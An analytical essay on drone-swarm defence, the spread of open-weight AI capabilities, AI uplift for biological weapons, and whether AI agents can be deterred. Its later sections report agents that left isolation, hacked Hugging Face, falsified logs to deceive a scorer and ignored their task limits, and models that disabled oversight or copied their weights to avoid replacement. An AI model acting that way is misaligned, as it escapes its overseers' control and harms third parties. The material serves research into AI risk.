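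Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones might do better than missiles, because they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn. They call a shift towards defence in swarm warfare "plausible but far from certain". Their example is a swarm attacking a single target, such as a warship, surrounded by defensive drones.

Terrorists can choose among many targets, which greatly weakens the defence in the invasion model. Suppose the border has 1,000 points instead of ten, and the attacker has one unit and the defender 100. The defender still has only a tenth of a unit at each point, so eight tenths of the attacking force gets through, as in the first row of the table, even though the defender has a hundred times the attacker's force. Stopping even this one-unit attack completely would take 500 units, because the force needed rises with the number of places to protect.

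Extra attackers are less of a problem for the defender than extra targets. Ten groups with one unit each, striking different places, would get eight units through a thin defence. But the 500 units that stop one such group would also stop all ten, since the units guarding each place can be used against any attacker. The pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe therefore still holds in principle, but no government is likely to pay for that level of defence at every market, school and bus station.

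The model also doesn't account for differences in how many people each target holds. A government could protect the hundred largest gatherings in the country and leave the rest unprotected. Attackers would then probably move to smaller crowds, so the number of attacks might hardly fall, but the worst of them would kill fewer people. Partial defence may therefore do more to prevent attacks that kill at least a thousand people than attacks that kill at least ten.

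### How well defences have worked

In a 2022 study of the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, Antonio Calcara and colleagues found that drones were vulnerable to air defences and jamming, and needed support from other forces to be effective. Azerbaijan's drones destroyed many Armenian tanks in 2020, but Armenia's air defences were weak and dated. This evidence is strongest for larger military drones in wars between organised forces. It applies less to small drones, and very little to attacks on people with no air defence.

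There is little early evidence of how well defences work against improvised drones. In January 2018, 13 home-made drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria. Russia said it had stopped them all with no injuries. A group called the Free Alawite Movement claimed to have destroyed an expensive air defence system, but Kallenborn found no independent support for the claim. By contrast, the 2019 attack on the Abqaiq oil plant succeeded even though the plant was far better defended than most targets.

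A much larger test came on the night of 7 September 2025, when Russia launched about 810 long-range drones and decoys at Ukraine. Ukraine's air force said it had shot down or jammed 747 of them, or 92 per cent. Its figures are hard to check, and decoys make the attack look larger than it was. At least four people died, roughly one for every 200 drones and decoys. Russia was mostly aiming at buildings and infrastructure, and people had time to reach shelters, so an attack designed to kill a crowd would have been deadlier. Even so, the number of deaths per drone was a hundredth of what Aguirre's figure would suggest.

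About 60 drones got through even though Ukraine intercepted 92 per cent. If Russia launched ten times as many and Ukraine intercepted the same share, about 600 would get through. Ukraine can maintain that share only if its defences grow with the attacks.

Whether defences can keep stopping drone swarms depends on the cost of each interception. A Patriot missile costs about $4 million, while estimates for a Russian long-range drone of the Shahed type mostly fall between $20,000 and $50,000. No country can afford to keep shooting down such drones with Patriots for long. Ukraine has therefore turned to machine guns, jamming and, increasingly, interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. Even if it uses three interceptors for every Shahed it brings down, they can cost less than the Shahed. This advantage disappears against a $600 drone, because a single interceptor costs several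 times as much.

Jamming is cheap by comparison and can stop many drones at once, but it works mainly by cutting the link between a drone and its pilot or by confusing its navigation, so autonomy makes it less effective. Kallenborn cites a US National Academies report which found that consumer and customised drones could increasingly operate without a radio link. If armed groups adopt autonomous weapons, jamming could lose much of its value at the same time as the number of attackers stops depending on the supply of pilots. Guns, nets and interceptor drones would still work, but each protects only a small area.

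Distance also helps defenders. Ukraine usually has warning of a Russian drone because the drone must fly for an hour or more. In June 2025 Ukraine avoided giving Russia such warning by launching 117 drones from lorries parked near Russian air bases. A terrorist group inside a city would also attack from nearby, so the high interception rates over Ukraine are probably a poor guide to how many drones police could stop.

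### When defence deters and whom it leaves exposed

A defence can stop most attacks without deterring them. Deterrence by denial works only if the attacker expects to fail and cares about failing. Suppose a group values a successful attack at 100 and, on the same scale, weighs the drones, people and risk of arrest involved at 20. If it doesn't fear retaliation, it will hold back only when the chance of success is below one in five, so a defence that defeats 85 per cent of attacks would deter it. If cheaper weapons reduced the 20 to 5, it would attack unless the defence defeated more than 95 per cent.

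Cheap drones therefore make denial harder even if each one is no more likely to get through defences. A group that is short of drones, as JNIM is, has good reason to avoid a well-defended base, but a group with thousands could attack it repeatedly and accept losing most of them.

Some attackers also gain from attacks that fail. London's Gatwick airport closed for about 30 hours in December 2018 after two drones were reported, although nothing was hit. A group that wants publicity may be satisfied with news coverage even if guards shoot down all its drones. Defences can still save lives in these cases, but they don't remove the motive to attack.

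Denial works best for a limited number of valuable sites, such as air bases, power stations and parliaments, whose owners can pay for protection. It also works better against rebels who need to win a particular battle than against terrorists who are willing to attack any crowd. When a site becomes too hard to attack, a group with other targets can attack those instead. Cartels in Mexico already use drones mainly in contested territory, against communities that have no air defence and often little policing.

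People in poor countries at war are even more exposed. Drones killed thousands of people in Sudan in 2025, although both sides have armies. Ukraine's defences depend on radar coverage, trained crews, factories and foreign aid, and few of the governments facing armed groups with drones have all of these. In such places, small attacks can continue for years even if defensive technology improves elsewhere.

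Large swarms also endanger the citizens of the states that own them. Only states can now produce hundreds of thousands of drones, and a state that used them on another country would risk retaliation against its capital and economy. If it used them on its own citizens, it would control the air defences as well as the swarm, and foreign governments might not intervene, so neither defences nor the threat of retaliation would offer those citizens much protection. Kallenborn warns that swarms could appeal to governments bent on genocide, and Maas and colleagues say the danger of internal repression needs more research.

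## What released AI models add to the number of capable actors

A drone attack on the scale that Russell fears would take hundreds of thousands of drones, and someone would have to build each one. An AI model only has to be trained once and can then be copied, so the number of people with a given AI capability can grow much faster than the number with a given weapon.

### How AI capability leaves the laboratories

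A few companies train the most capable models. Other people get the same capabilities when a developer publishes a model's weights, when somebody steals them, or when training becomes cheap enough for more developers to catch up.

Models with published weights reach users with very little protection against misuse. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that the safeguards of two leading Chinese models hardly interfered with its hacking tests.

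Stolen weights are easy to carry. Kimi K3, one of the largest published models, is about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, so it would fit on a portable hard drive. The effect on the number of capable actors depends on whether the thief shares the model. An intelligence service would probably keep it to itself, which would strengthen one already powerful government. A thief who posts the weights online makes them available to everyone. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on a public forum.

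As the computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls, more actors can build one, even if no developer publishes its weights and nobody steals them. DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than the original GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, on an index of overall capability from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-V3 took less than a sixth of the computation to train. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on the same index less than six months after GPT-5's release, with about a tenth of the training computation, though Epoch labels its computation figure for GPT-5 speculative.

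Some of this saving may come from distillation, or training a model on the answers of a better one. This lets a developer copy part of a closed model's ability without access to its weights. In July 2026 the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were doing this illicitly, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*.

### Proliferation by default

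The argument known as "proliferation by default" is based on falling training costs. Suppose a model that can guide an amateur through making a weapon costs a billion dollars to train at first, and the cost of matching it falls by 90% a year. Only a handful of companies can afford to train the first version. Three years later, matching it costs a million dollars, which thousands of organisations can afford, possibly including some armed groups. This holds even if the first developer has kept its weights secure. The capability spreads unless governments keep intervening to stop it, and they have more developers to watch every year.

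The policy researcher Helen Toner notes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a task which needs a world-class computing cluster will often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. She thinks AI develops the way nuclear technology would have if bombs had needed less and less uranium over time. Inspectors could at first have watched a few mines and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have had to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

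The argument is more convincing about the direction of change than about its speed. Nobody knows whether costs will keep falling at the recent rate. Training a strong model still takes millions of dollars and a skilled team, so an armed group is unlikely to train its own soon. It is more likely to obtain one because several companies reach that level and one of them releases its model, as in the unilateralist's curse.

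There are signs that some developers have become more cautious. An @IT article summarising an analysis by the research firm RedMonk reports that the delay between announcing a model and publishing its weights has generally grown, though increasingly for commercial reasons. In August, the Chinese company Z.ai at first let only selected security partners use its GLM-5.3 model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By mid-October, Epoch was listing GLM-5.3 as the top open model for hacking, so the restriction lasted about two months at most.

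### How far open models lag behind closed ones

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models lag the best closed models by four months on average. For each day since the start of the year, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The lag rises to six months if the open model must score strictly higher than the closed one. An earlier Epoch estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the overall gap may have widened slightly.

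The gap between released and closed models seems to have narrowed for hacking. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the lag was six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as February's Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks, but was closer to Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on long simulated attacks against a company network. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also found GLM-5.2 on a par with Opus 4.6 at hacking, and with a closed model from December 2025 overall.

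Newer figures are similar. Mozilla, a software non-profit that campaigns for open models, estimated an overall lag of 4.4 months in September 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its research on the subject, gives six to seven months for hacking as of October, based on GLM-5.3. But Z.ai, which developed the model, reported that it beat its American rivals on one hacking benchmark.

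All of these numbers may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, probably because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models?* concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers of closed models also leave some of their best models unreleased. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

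But even a lag of 14 months, twice AISI's upper figure, would keep a capability from the public only briefly. A criminal whom Anthropic banned from using Opus 4.6 in February 2026 could have downloaded a model with similar hacking skills in June. Restricting access to a closed model therefore delays the people it keeps out by about the length of the lag.

The delay is longer for people without expensive hardware. Kimi K3 needs a setup of 64 or more specialised chips, by Mozilla's reckoning, and Mozilla describes it as open but not runnable by most who hold it. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top on the index Mozilla used. In August 2025, however, Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models of a year or less before. People can also rent the hardware. At advertised prices, AISI estimated, one long simulated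 attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against $85 with the comparable Claude models. (A company that rents out the hardware can at least refuse a customer.)

### Weapons that need expertise and weapons that need material

A released model can do the work of a teacher or a programmer but can't replace an enrichment plant, so it helps most with weapons that are hard to make mainly because they require skill.

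Hacking is limited mainly by skill, since an attacker needs little else beyond a computer and a connection. Nuclear weapons are limited mainly by access to material, as the Nth Country Experiment suggested. An AI model might save engineering time for a government that already has enrichment plants, but this would mostly help states that are already close to a bomb. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that the need for scarce material made controls on nuclear weapons at least somewhat enforceable. Inspectors have no comparable material to track for weapons that depend on expertise.

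Biological weapons dominate the debate about AI and mass killing because they are more like hacking than like nuclear weapons. Much of the equipment has ordinary uses, and skill is a large part of what attackers lack. Aum Shinrikyo had money, premises and trained scientists, but the anthrax it released in Tokyo in 1993 was a strain used in animal vaccines and harmed nobody. Better advice might have prevented that mistake, but it would not necessarily have given the cult manual skill, good laboratory habits or the ability to notice when an experiment had failed without obvious signs.

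For drones, the missing expertise is mostly in software. A released model that writes good code might help a small group make its drones fly themselves, but it would not supply more drones.

### A laboratory trial of AI help for novices

The best evidence on whether AI gives people practical laboratory skill comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They had eight weeks in summer 2025, without a teacher, to complete five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

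Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Nine successes are too few to show much about AI's effect. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

The results for individual tasks were more informative. The group with AI succeeded more often than the other group on four of the five tasks, and on average its members got further before they failed. Hong and colleagues pooled the results after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong answers when a task required them to analyse genetic sequences. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

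A factor of 1.4 could still matter if it applied at every step of a long chain. In Sandberg and Nelson's model, a person with a one in ten chance of success at each of six steps has a one in a million chance overall. Multiplying the chance at each step by 1.4 raises the overall chance to about one in 130,000, and multiplying it by 2.62 raises it to about one in 3,100. But the trial gives some reason to doubt that the gains compound like this. Its pooled estimate for completing all three core tasks was a factor of 1.3, no higher than for one task, perhaps because the same few able people succeed at every task with or without AI.

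The trial tested models from mid-2025, and no comparable laboratory trial has tested their successors. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026), a review, cites a newer study of computer-based tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. AI evidently helps people much more with questions than with laboratory work. The review also suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they ask better questions and can spot bad answers. Hong and colleagues saw no such pattern, though they could look for it in only one task.

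Developers have mostly acted on risks they could not rule out. During 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced stronger biological safeguards for new models as a precaution, without having shown that those models could guide a novice through every step of making a weapon. A later assessment is more reassuring but is based on less evidence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus using either the company's new model, Beam, or Kimi K3. It concluded that neither model gave novices material help.

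The trial doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Reflection acknowledges the small sample and a significant outlier, which make the result uncertain in either direction. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The trial was also meant to show how much risk Beam would add to a world that already had Kimi K3. This is a sensible question for one company to ask about one release, but if every developer compares its model only with the previous one, small increases could add up to a large one without any developer finding a reason to stop.

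### New attackers or stronger old ones?

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its Claude model in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers disguised the work in their prompts as defensive testing for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in only for a few important decisions. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude's reports to the hackers overstated its results and sometimes included passwords that didn't work. Outside experts complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail to check its account.

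If the account is right, AI did not increase the number of capable actors in this case. Chinese state hackers could already break into companies, and Claude gave them more labour. In *Democratizing Harm*, Kreps (2021) predicted a similar effect for armed groups and criminals, describing AI as a multiplier for what they already do. A team that can attack 30 targets at once instead of five will do more damage, which a count of actors doesn't measure.

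There is some evidence that AI has enabled new actors to cause harm on a small scale. In August 2025, Anthropic described a ransomware seller based in Britain who apparently could not have written the software without Claude. The harm this made possible was extortion, and even the most destructive cyberattacks have so far done mainly financial damage. NotPetya, which Russian military hackers released in 2017, did an estimated $10 billion of damage and is not known to have killed anyone. No public case shows that AI has made a new actor capable of killing a thousand or more people.

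Both cases also involved a closed model, so Anthropic could detect the users and close their accounts. According to Axios, researchers at the security company Dream found in August 2026 that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Public evidence about AI misuse comes largely from companies watching their own customers, so it probably misses much of what people do with released models.

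### The adaptation buffer

Restricting access may only delay the spread of dangerous AI capabilities. Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread an "adaptation buffer", and argues that governments and companies should use it to build defences. She was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. Toner accepts the danger but thinks this policy would have to become steadily more invasive while growing less effective. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling the spread of AI gets harder as developers multiply, and that societies should also reduce the harm AI does at any given level of spread.

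Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the open release of new capabilities, and researchers can forecast dangerous ones earlier, so that work on defences starts before the first capable model exists. A defence will be ready in time if

forecast lead + lag ≥ time needed to build the defence.

Without a forecast, defenders have only the lag of four to seven months, which is enough time only for quick defences. A year's warning would give them 16 to 19 months in total.

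Even in software, where defenders can respond quickly, they can have little time to prevent an attack. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, after Mozilla had published the fixes but before users received them. Defenders had found and repaired the flaws first, but attackers could use the repairs to locate them. Mozilla can shorten that interval because it controls the updates. Hospitals have a harder problem. Microsoft fixed the flaw behind the WannaCry ransomware in March 2017, two months before the attack, but WannaCry still disrupted about a third of NHS trusts in England because many had not installed the fix or were running older systems. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI says that a hospital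 can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

Some equipment in power stations and water plants stays in use for decades, so replacing it would take far longer than any plausible buffer. Until it is replaced, its owners can disconnect it from the internet or monitor it more closely if they know about the threat and have the staff. In June 2026 the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure the risk were slowing preparations.

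Defenders also need access to the better models during the buffer. Safeguards that cannot tell defenders from attackers waste part of the delay they are meant to create. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use closed models for its defence, but their safeguards blocked the requests, according to @IT. It used a GLM model instead.

Biological defences are slower still. The first Covid-19 vaccines received emergency approval about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. This was a record, and most of the world waited much longer for doses. Researchers have worked on a universal flu vaccine, one of Toner's examples, for decades without success. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, another of her examples, could be in place within months, but it depends on political support. The US rules she mentions came from an executive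 order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short or the defences too hard to build, and she is pessimistic about the world's chances if several such threats arrive within a few years. She judged in 2025 that the buffer for AI help with known pathogens had already begun. Stockpiles of masks, better ventilation and routine monitoring for new diseases would help against almost any airborne outbreak, natural or deliberate, so governments can put these in place before they know what the next model will be able to do.

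## AI agents as actors and whether they can be deterred

In the misuse cases described so far, people chose to do harm and used a model as a tool. To be a destructive actor in its own right, an AI agent would have to pursue a goal that nobody assigned, keep acting after its operator wanted it to stop, and control enough money, computing power or weapons to cause harm above the threshold. An agent has a goal here if its actions reliably steer events towards a particular outcome, whether or not it is conscious.

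*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), a law review article, gives a similar list: goals that conflict with people's, strategic reasoning, and at least moderate power. Strategic reasoning means predicting what others will do and planning around it. An agent without it would not expect anyone to shut it down, so people could probably stop it easily. A moderately powerful system has some chance of escaping human control but would still risk a lot in an open conflict. Salib and Goldstein think today's systems are less powerful than that because people can turn them off.

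Training can accidentally give an AI a goal that nobody assigned. Developers reward a system for behaviour that usually accompanies what they want, and the system may learn to pursue something else that earns the same reward. In one experiment, OpenAI trained an AI to race a boat in a video game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The AI learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

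### From a malfunction to a self-sustaining system

A weapon that malfunctions is not an actor, even if it kills people. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after the system classified the plane as a missile attacking its radar. The Patriot was performing the task it was designed for, but it made an error.

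It is harder to tell whether an agent that exceeds its instructions has a goal of its own. Such an agent pursues its assigned goal by means that its operator has forbidden or never considered. It has a goal of its own if it would keep using those means after they stopped serving the assigned one.

A self-sustaining AI system would run on computers its developer could not reach, pay for them with money it had earned or stolen, and copy itself to other computers when someone shut one down. If its weights were already public, it would not have to steal them. If it had a harmful goal and enough resources, it would be an independent actor, just as an armed group is. Salib and Goldstein cite a 2025 paper by Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research institute, for the view that governments might have to shut down the global internet to stop such a system.

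### The incidents of 2026

The most detailed evidence about agents that exceed their instructions comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 then took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI gave three outside researchers access to the records, two of them from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

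Around 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and most of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. Many had a task that could not be completed as instructed. Within hours they had found answers that would have passed, but they wrote in their reasoning that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked. It did not exist in the form they described, so they could have passed by just submitting their answers.

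According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI says the models had no malicious intent and were only trying to solve the test. If so, they exceeded their instructions but had no goal of their own. But without being told to, they also worked to help what they called the "collective", even when this could not improve their own results, and some ruined their own chances in order to get information for the others. However, OpenAI had trained its agents to cooperate with one another in some settings, and they may have mistaken each other's messages for instructions. At most, they partly met the condition of having a goal nobody had assigned them.

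The agents kept going for days without human direction. OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that agents had used its systems to communicate in unexpected ways as early as May. A company can't stop an attack it doesn't know about, so for those days the agents were independent in practice. But they still depended on OpenAI's computers. Early on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs, and the attack faded. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

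They had enough resources to break into a technology company. They caused no known deaths, so the incident falls well below even a threshold of ten deaths.

Wijk and colleagues had only six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, and could not rule out that it had misled them. They did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full inquiry should cover that question and might take weeks or months.

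Two other findings from 2026 are weaker evidence of machine actors. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during security tests that it had misconfigured. The models had been told to hack, so the breaches show agents doing assigned work against the wrong targets. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. An unsanctioned action shows that an agent overstepped its instructions, but not that it had a goal of its own or could outlast its operator. The rate still matters for anyone who runs many agents. If each run had the same 8 per cent chance of including an unsanctioned action and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one such run among 50 would be about 99 per cent.

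### How many actors a thousand copies are

Salib and Goldstein also think that millions of coordinated copies with identical goals could count as one decision-maker. The July agents come close to this in some respects, and their decisions were clearly not statistically independent. Only about 20 per cent of the agents on the message board were involved in the attack until one found a way to read data it should not have had access to. Participation then rose steeply, and more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in.

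But the agents behaved like separate actors. They divided up work, argued over shared equipment and pressed reluctant members to keep promises. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically. One agent called the attack malicious and did not take part.

Shared weights explain only part of this agreement. GPT-5.6 Sol agents joined alongside agents of the research model, so different models could cooperate. Agents with the same weights had also worked alone on separate tasks until the message board let them communicate. Hundreds of similar agents with similar problems then became something like an organisation. One agent with a large budget issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it.

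If actors are counted by the smallest group that could attack over the others' objections, the 700 agents were more than one actor but fewer than 700. No agent needed the whole group's permission, and the one that stayed out did not stop the others. But Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent could not have reached alone, so the whole attack probably required several agents. Nobody has tried to estimate how many.

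For prevention, the exact number of copies matters less than what they share. A developer that finds a flaw in one copy can correct it in every copy it controls. If the developer misses the flaw, it remains in all of them, and cutting off communication between agents may then be the best way to stop one from sharing what it discovers with the rest.

### What deterrence needs from its target

A threat of punishment deters only a target that has something to lose, understands the threat, believes it and can hold back. The July attack accidentally tested all four conditions, because the agents thought they were threatened with disqualification.

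Agents with impossible tasks had nothing to lose by cheating, because they would fail whether they were honest or the scorer caught them. The cost *C* in the inequality *r* × *C* > *s* × *G* was therefore zero, and no probability of detection could have deterred them. Some that thought they had already spoiled their chances took part in experiments likely to end their own runs. One of them wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

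An agent that still had a chance of passing was more careful. It had prepared an extra trick, but deleted it minutes before finishing, after estimating that it had less than a 5 per cent chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20 per cent chance of ruining its result. The agent apparently still meant to submit an answer obtained by cheating. This is only one case, but it suggests that some agents weigh losses much as deterrence theory requires.

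The agents understood and believed the threat, even though it was imaginary. They responded mainly by trying to hide what they had done. At least 20 per cent of those studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions. About 7 per cent falsified some entries, though only in small tests as far as the researchers could tell. A threat to punish whatever a monitor detects gives an agent a reason to deceive the monitor, which lowers *r*. People also deceive monitors, but agents that share a message board can spread a working method within hours.

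Some agents held back, but this was rare. One considered emailing a stranger to ask for access to data, asked the other agents for consent, and dropped the idea when one of them vetoed it as social engineering. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using stolen credentials. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, and none tried to alert a human. A promise from one agent would not have bound the others, so a government that deterred one copy could not assume it had deterred them all.

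### RAND's wargame and Johnson's objection

Older work on machines and deterrence was mostly about military systems that misread their opponents. For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND ran a wargame about a future crisis in East Asia that set China against the United States and its allies. Human players commanded forces that included autonomous systems, and they signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy these systems had. The speed of the systems led to escalation the players had not intended. The researchers concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding the signals used in deterrence, especially signals meant to calm a crisis. They also thought crewed forces might deter better than uncrewed ones.

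It was a single exploratory game, and its players had to imagine how future machines would behave. Its conclusion about signals also predates current language models. Salib and Goldstein cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4 matched or outperformed people on most tests of inferring what others believe and want. An agent that does well on such tests could still misjudge a naval manoeuvre, but it is no longer obvious that it would fail to understand a plain warning.

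The political scientist James Johnson went further in a 2020 article, "Deterrence in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy", arguing that existing theories of deterrence do not apply once intelligent machines enter the nuclear enterprise, because these theories depend on human psychology and on people trying to influence other people. This is a good objection to theories that rely on fear, but it is less convincing against the simple inequality, which requires only that the target compare what it could lose with what it could gain. The July agents made this comparison explicitly, sometimes with percentages. They were hard to deter mainly because they had so little to lose, a problem that deterrence theory already recognises in suicide attackers.

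The obvious threat against an AI is to shut it down or change its goals. Salib and Goldstein describe experiments in which researchers told models that systems with different goals would replace them. Some of the models tried to disable oversight or to copy what they took to be their own weights to another server. A system that acts to avoid replacement has something to lose, but it could also respond to the threat by attacking first. Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that earlier writers neglected this possibility and concentrated on an AI that pursues its assigned objective in an unforeseen way, rather than one that sees people as a threat to its existence.

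Deterrence by denial depends less on what its target wants or believes. When Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials, the remaining agents lost access regardless. A developer can also retrain an agent it still controls, which no government can do with a cult. Developers have money and reputations to lose, so a government can threaten the developer instead of the agent if it knows who developed the agent. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face could tell an autonomous agent had broken in but not which model was behind it until OpenAI came forward. A self-sustaining system might have no developer who could still stop it.

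### Goldstein on war and bargaining

If a powerful AI could not be switched off, people might have to bargain with it. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) applies a standard theory of war to this case. He assumes AI systems with roughly human-level abilities, strategic reasoning and goals that conflict with humanity's. They would not need a government to fight, because most wars are civil wars and loosely organised guerrillas can sustain one.

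War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so according to the theory, both would do better to agree on a division that reflects their strength. Suppose an AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning everything, and war damage would take a tenth of the total from each side. War is worth 0.2 to the AI (0.3 − 0.1) and 0.6 to humanity (0.7 − 0.1), so any deal that gives the AI between 0.2 and 0.4 is better for both than war. Goldstein identifies three reasons why they might fail to reach such a deal.

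The AI and humanity may disagree about who would win. If the AI puts its chance of winning at 60 per cent, it will demand at least 0.5, while humanity will offer no more than 0.4. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is likely, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought a war of this kind before.

The balance of power may also be shifting. If the AI's chance of winning soon rises to 70 per cent, it will accept no less than 0.6, leaving humanity at most 0.4. Humanity can expect 0.6 by fighting now, so it may attack before that happens, even though both sides would prefer a lasting deal. The AI could promise not to renegotiate, but nobody could enforce that promise.

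Finally, the two sides may have no obvious way to limit a war once it starts. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities, respect a border or treat prisoners decently because each side has cities, borders and captured soldiers of its own to protect. An AI may have none of these, so the two sides could not trade restraint in the same way.

To address these causes, Goldstein proposes better measurement of AI capabilities, a cap on their growth, and AI systems that analyse information much as people do. He also suggests giving AI systems physical territory or a part in democratic politics. Measurement and a cap would be useful even if no AI ever had goals of its own. Giving AI systems territory is much harder to justify, because it would provide a possible enemy with a secure base in the hope that it would then have more to lose.

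The model can represent one superintelligent agent or a union of many, but it treats humanity as a single side. Rival governments would probably each have their own AI systems, and some might rather ally with an AI than with each other. The ability to retrain an AI also creates an obstacle to bargaining that ordinary wars don't have, because an AI that laid down its weapons would have to trust people not to change its goals afterwards.

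### Giving AI systems something to lose

Salib and Goldstein observe that a threat cannot deter an AI that already expects the worst outcome. A company that owns an AI with unwanted goals will normally shut it down or retrain it, and the law lets it do so, so fines or criminal penalties add no further deterrent. Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone, with higher numbers for better outcomes.

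| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In this prisoner's dilemma between humans and an AI, each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each ends up with 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if neither attacked. "Attack" is meant broadly. For humans, it includes retraining an AI or switching it off, which software companies routinely do to their products.

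A legal right not to be deleted could give an AI a reason to obey rather than fight back, but the solution is fragile. Humans would still exploit the AI, but less harshly. In one version of the game, the AI then gets 1,500 from obeying and humans get 3,500, which both prefer to the alternatives. For this to work, the AI has to get more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting back, and humans more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone, so the total must exceed 4,000. If an unopposed attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no split would give both sides enough. The AI would also have to believe that people would keep respecting the right as its abilities grew.

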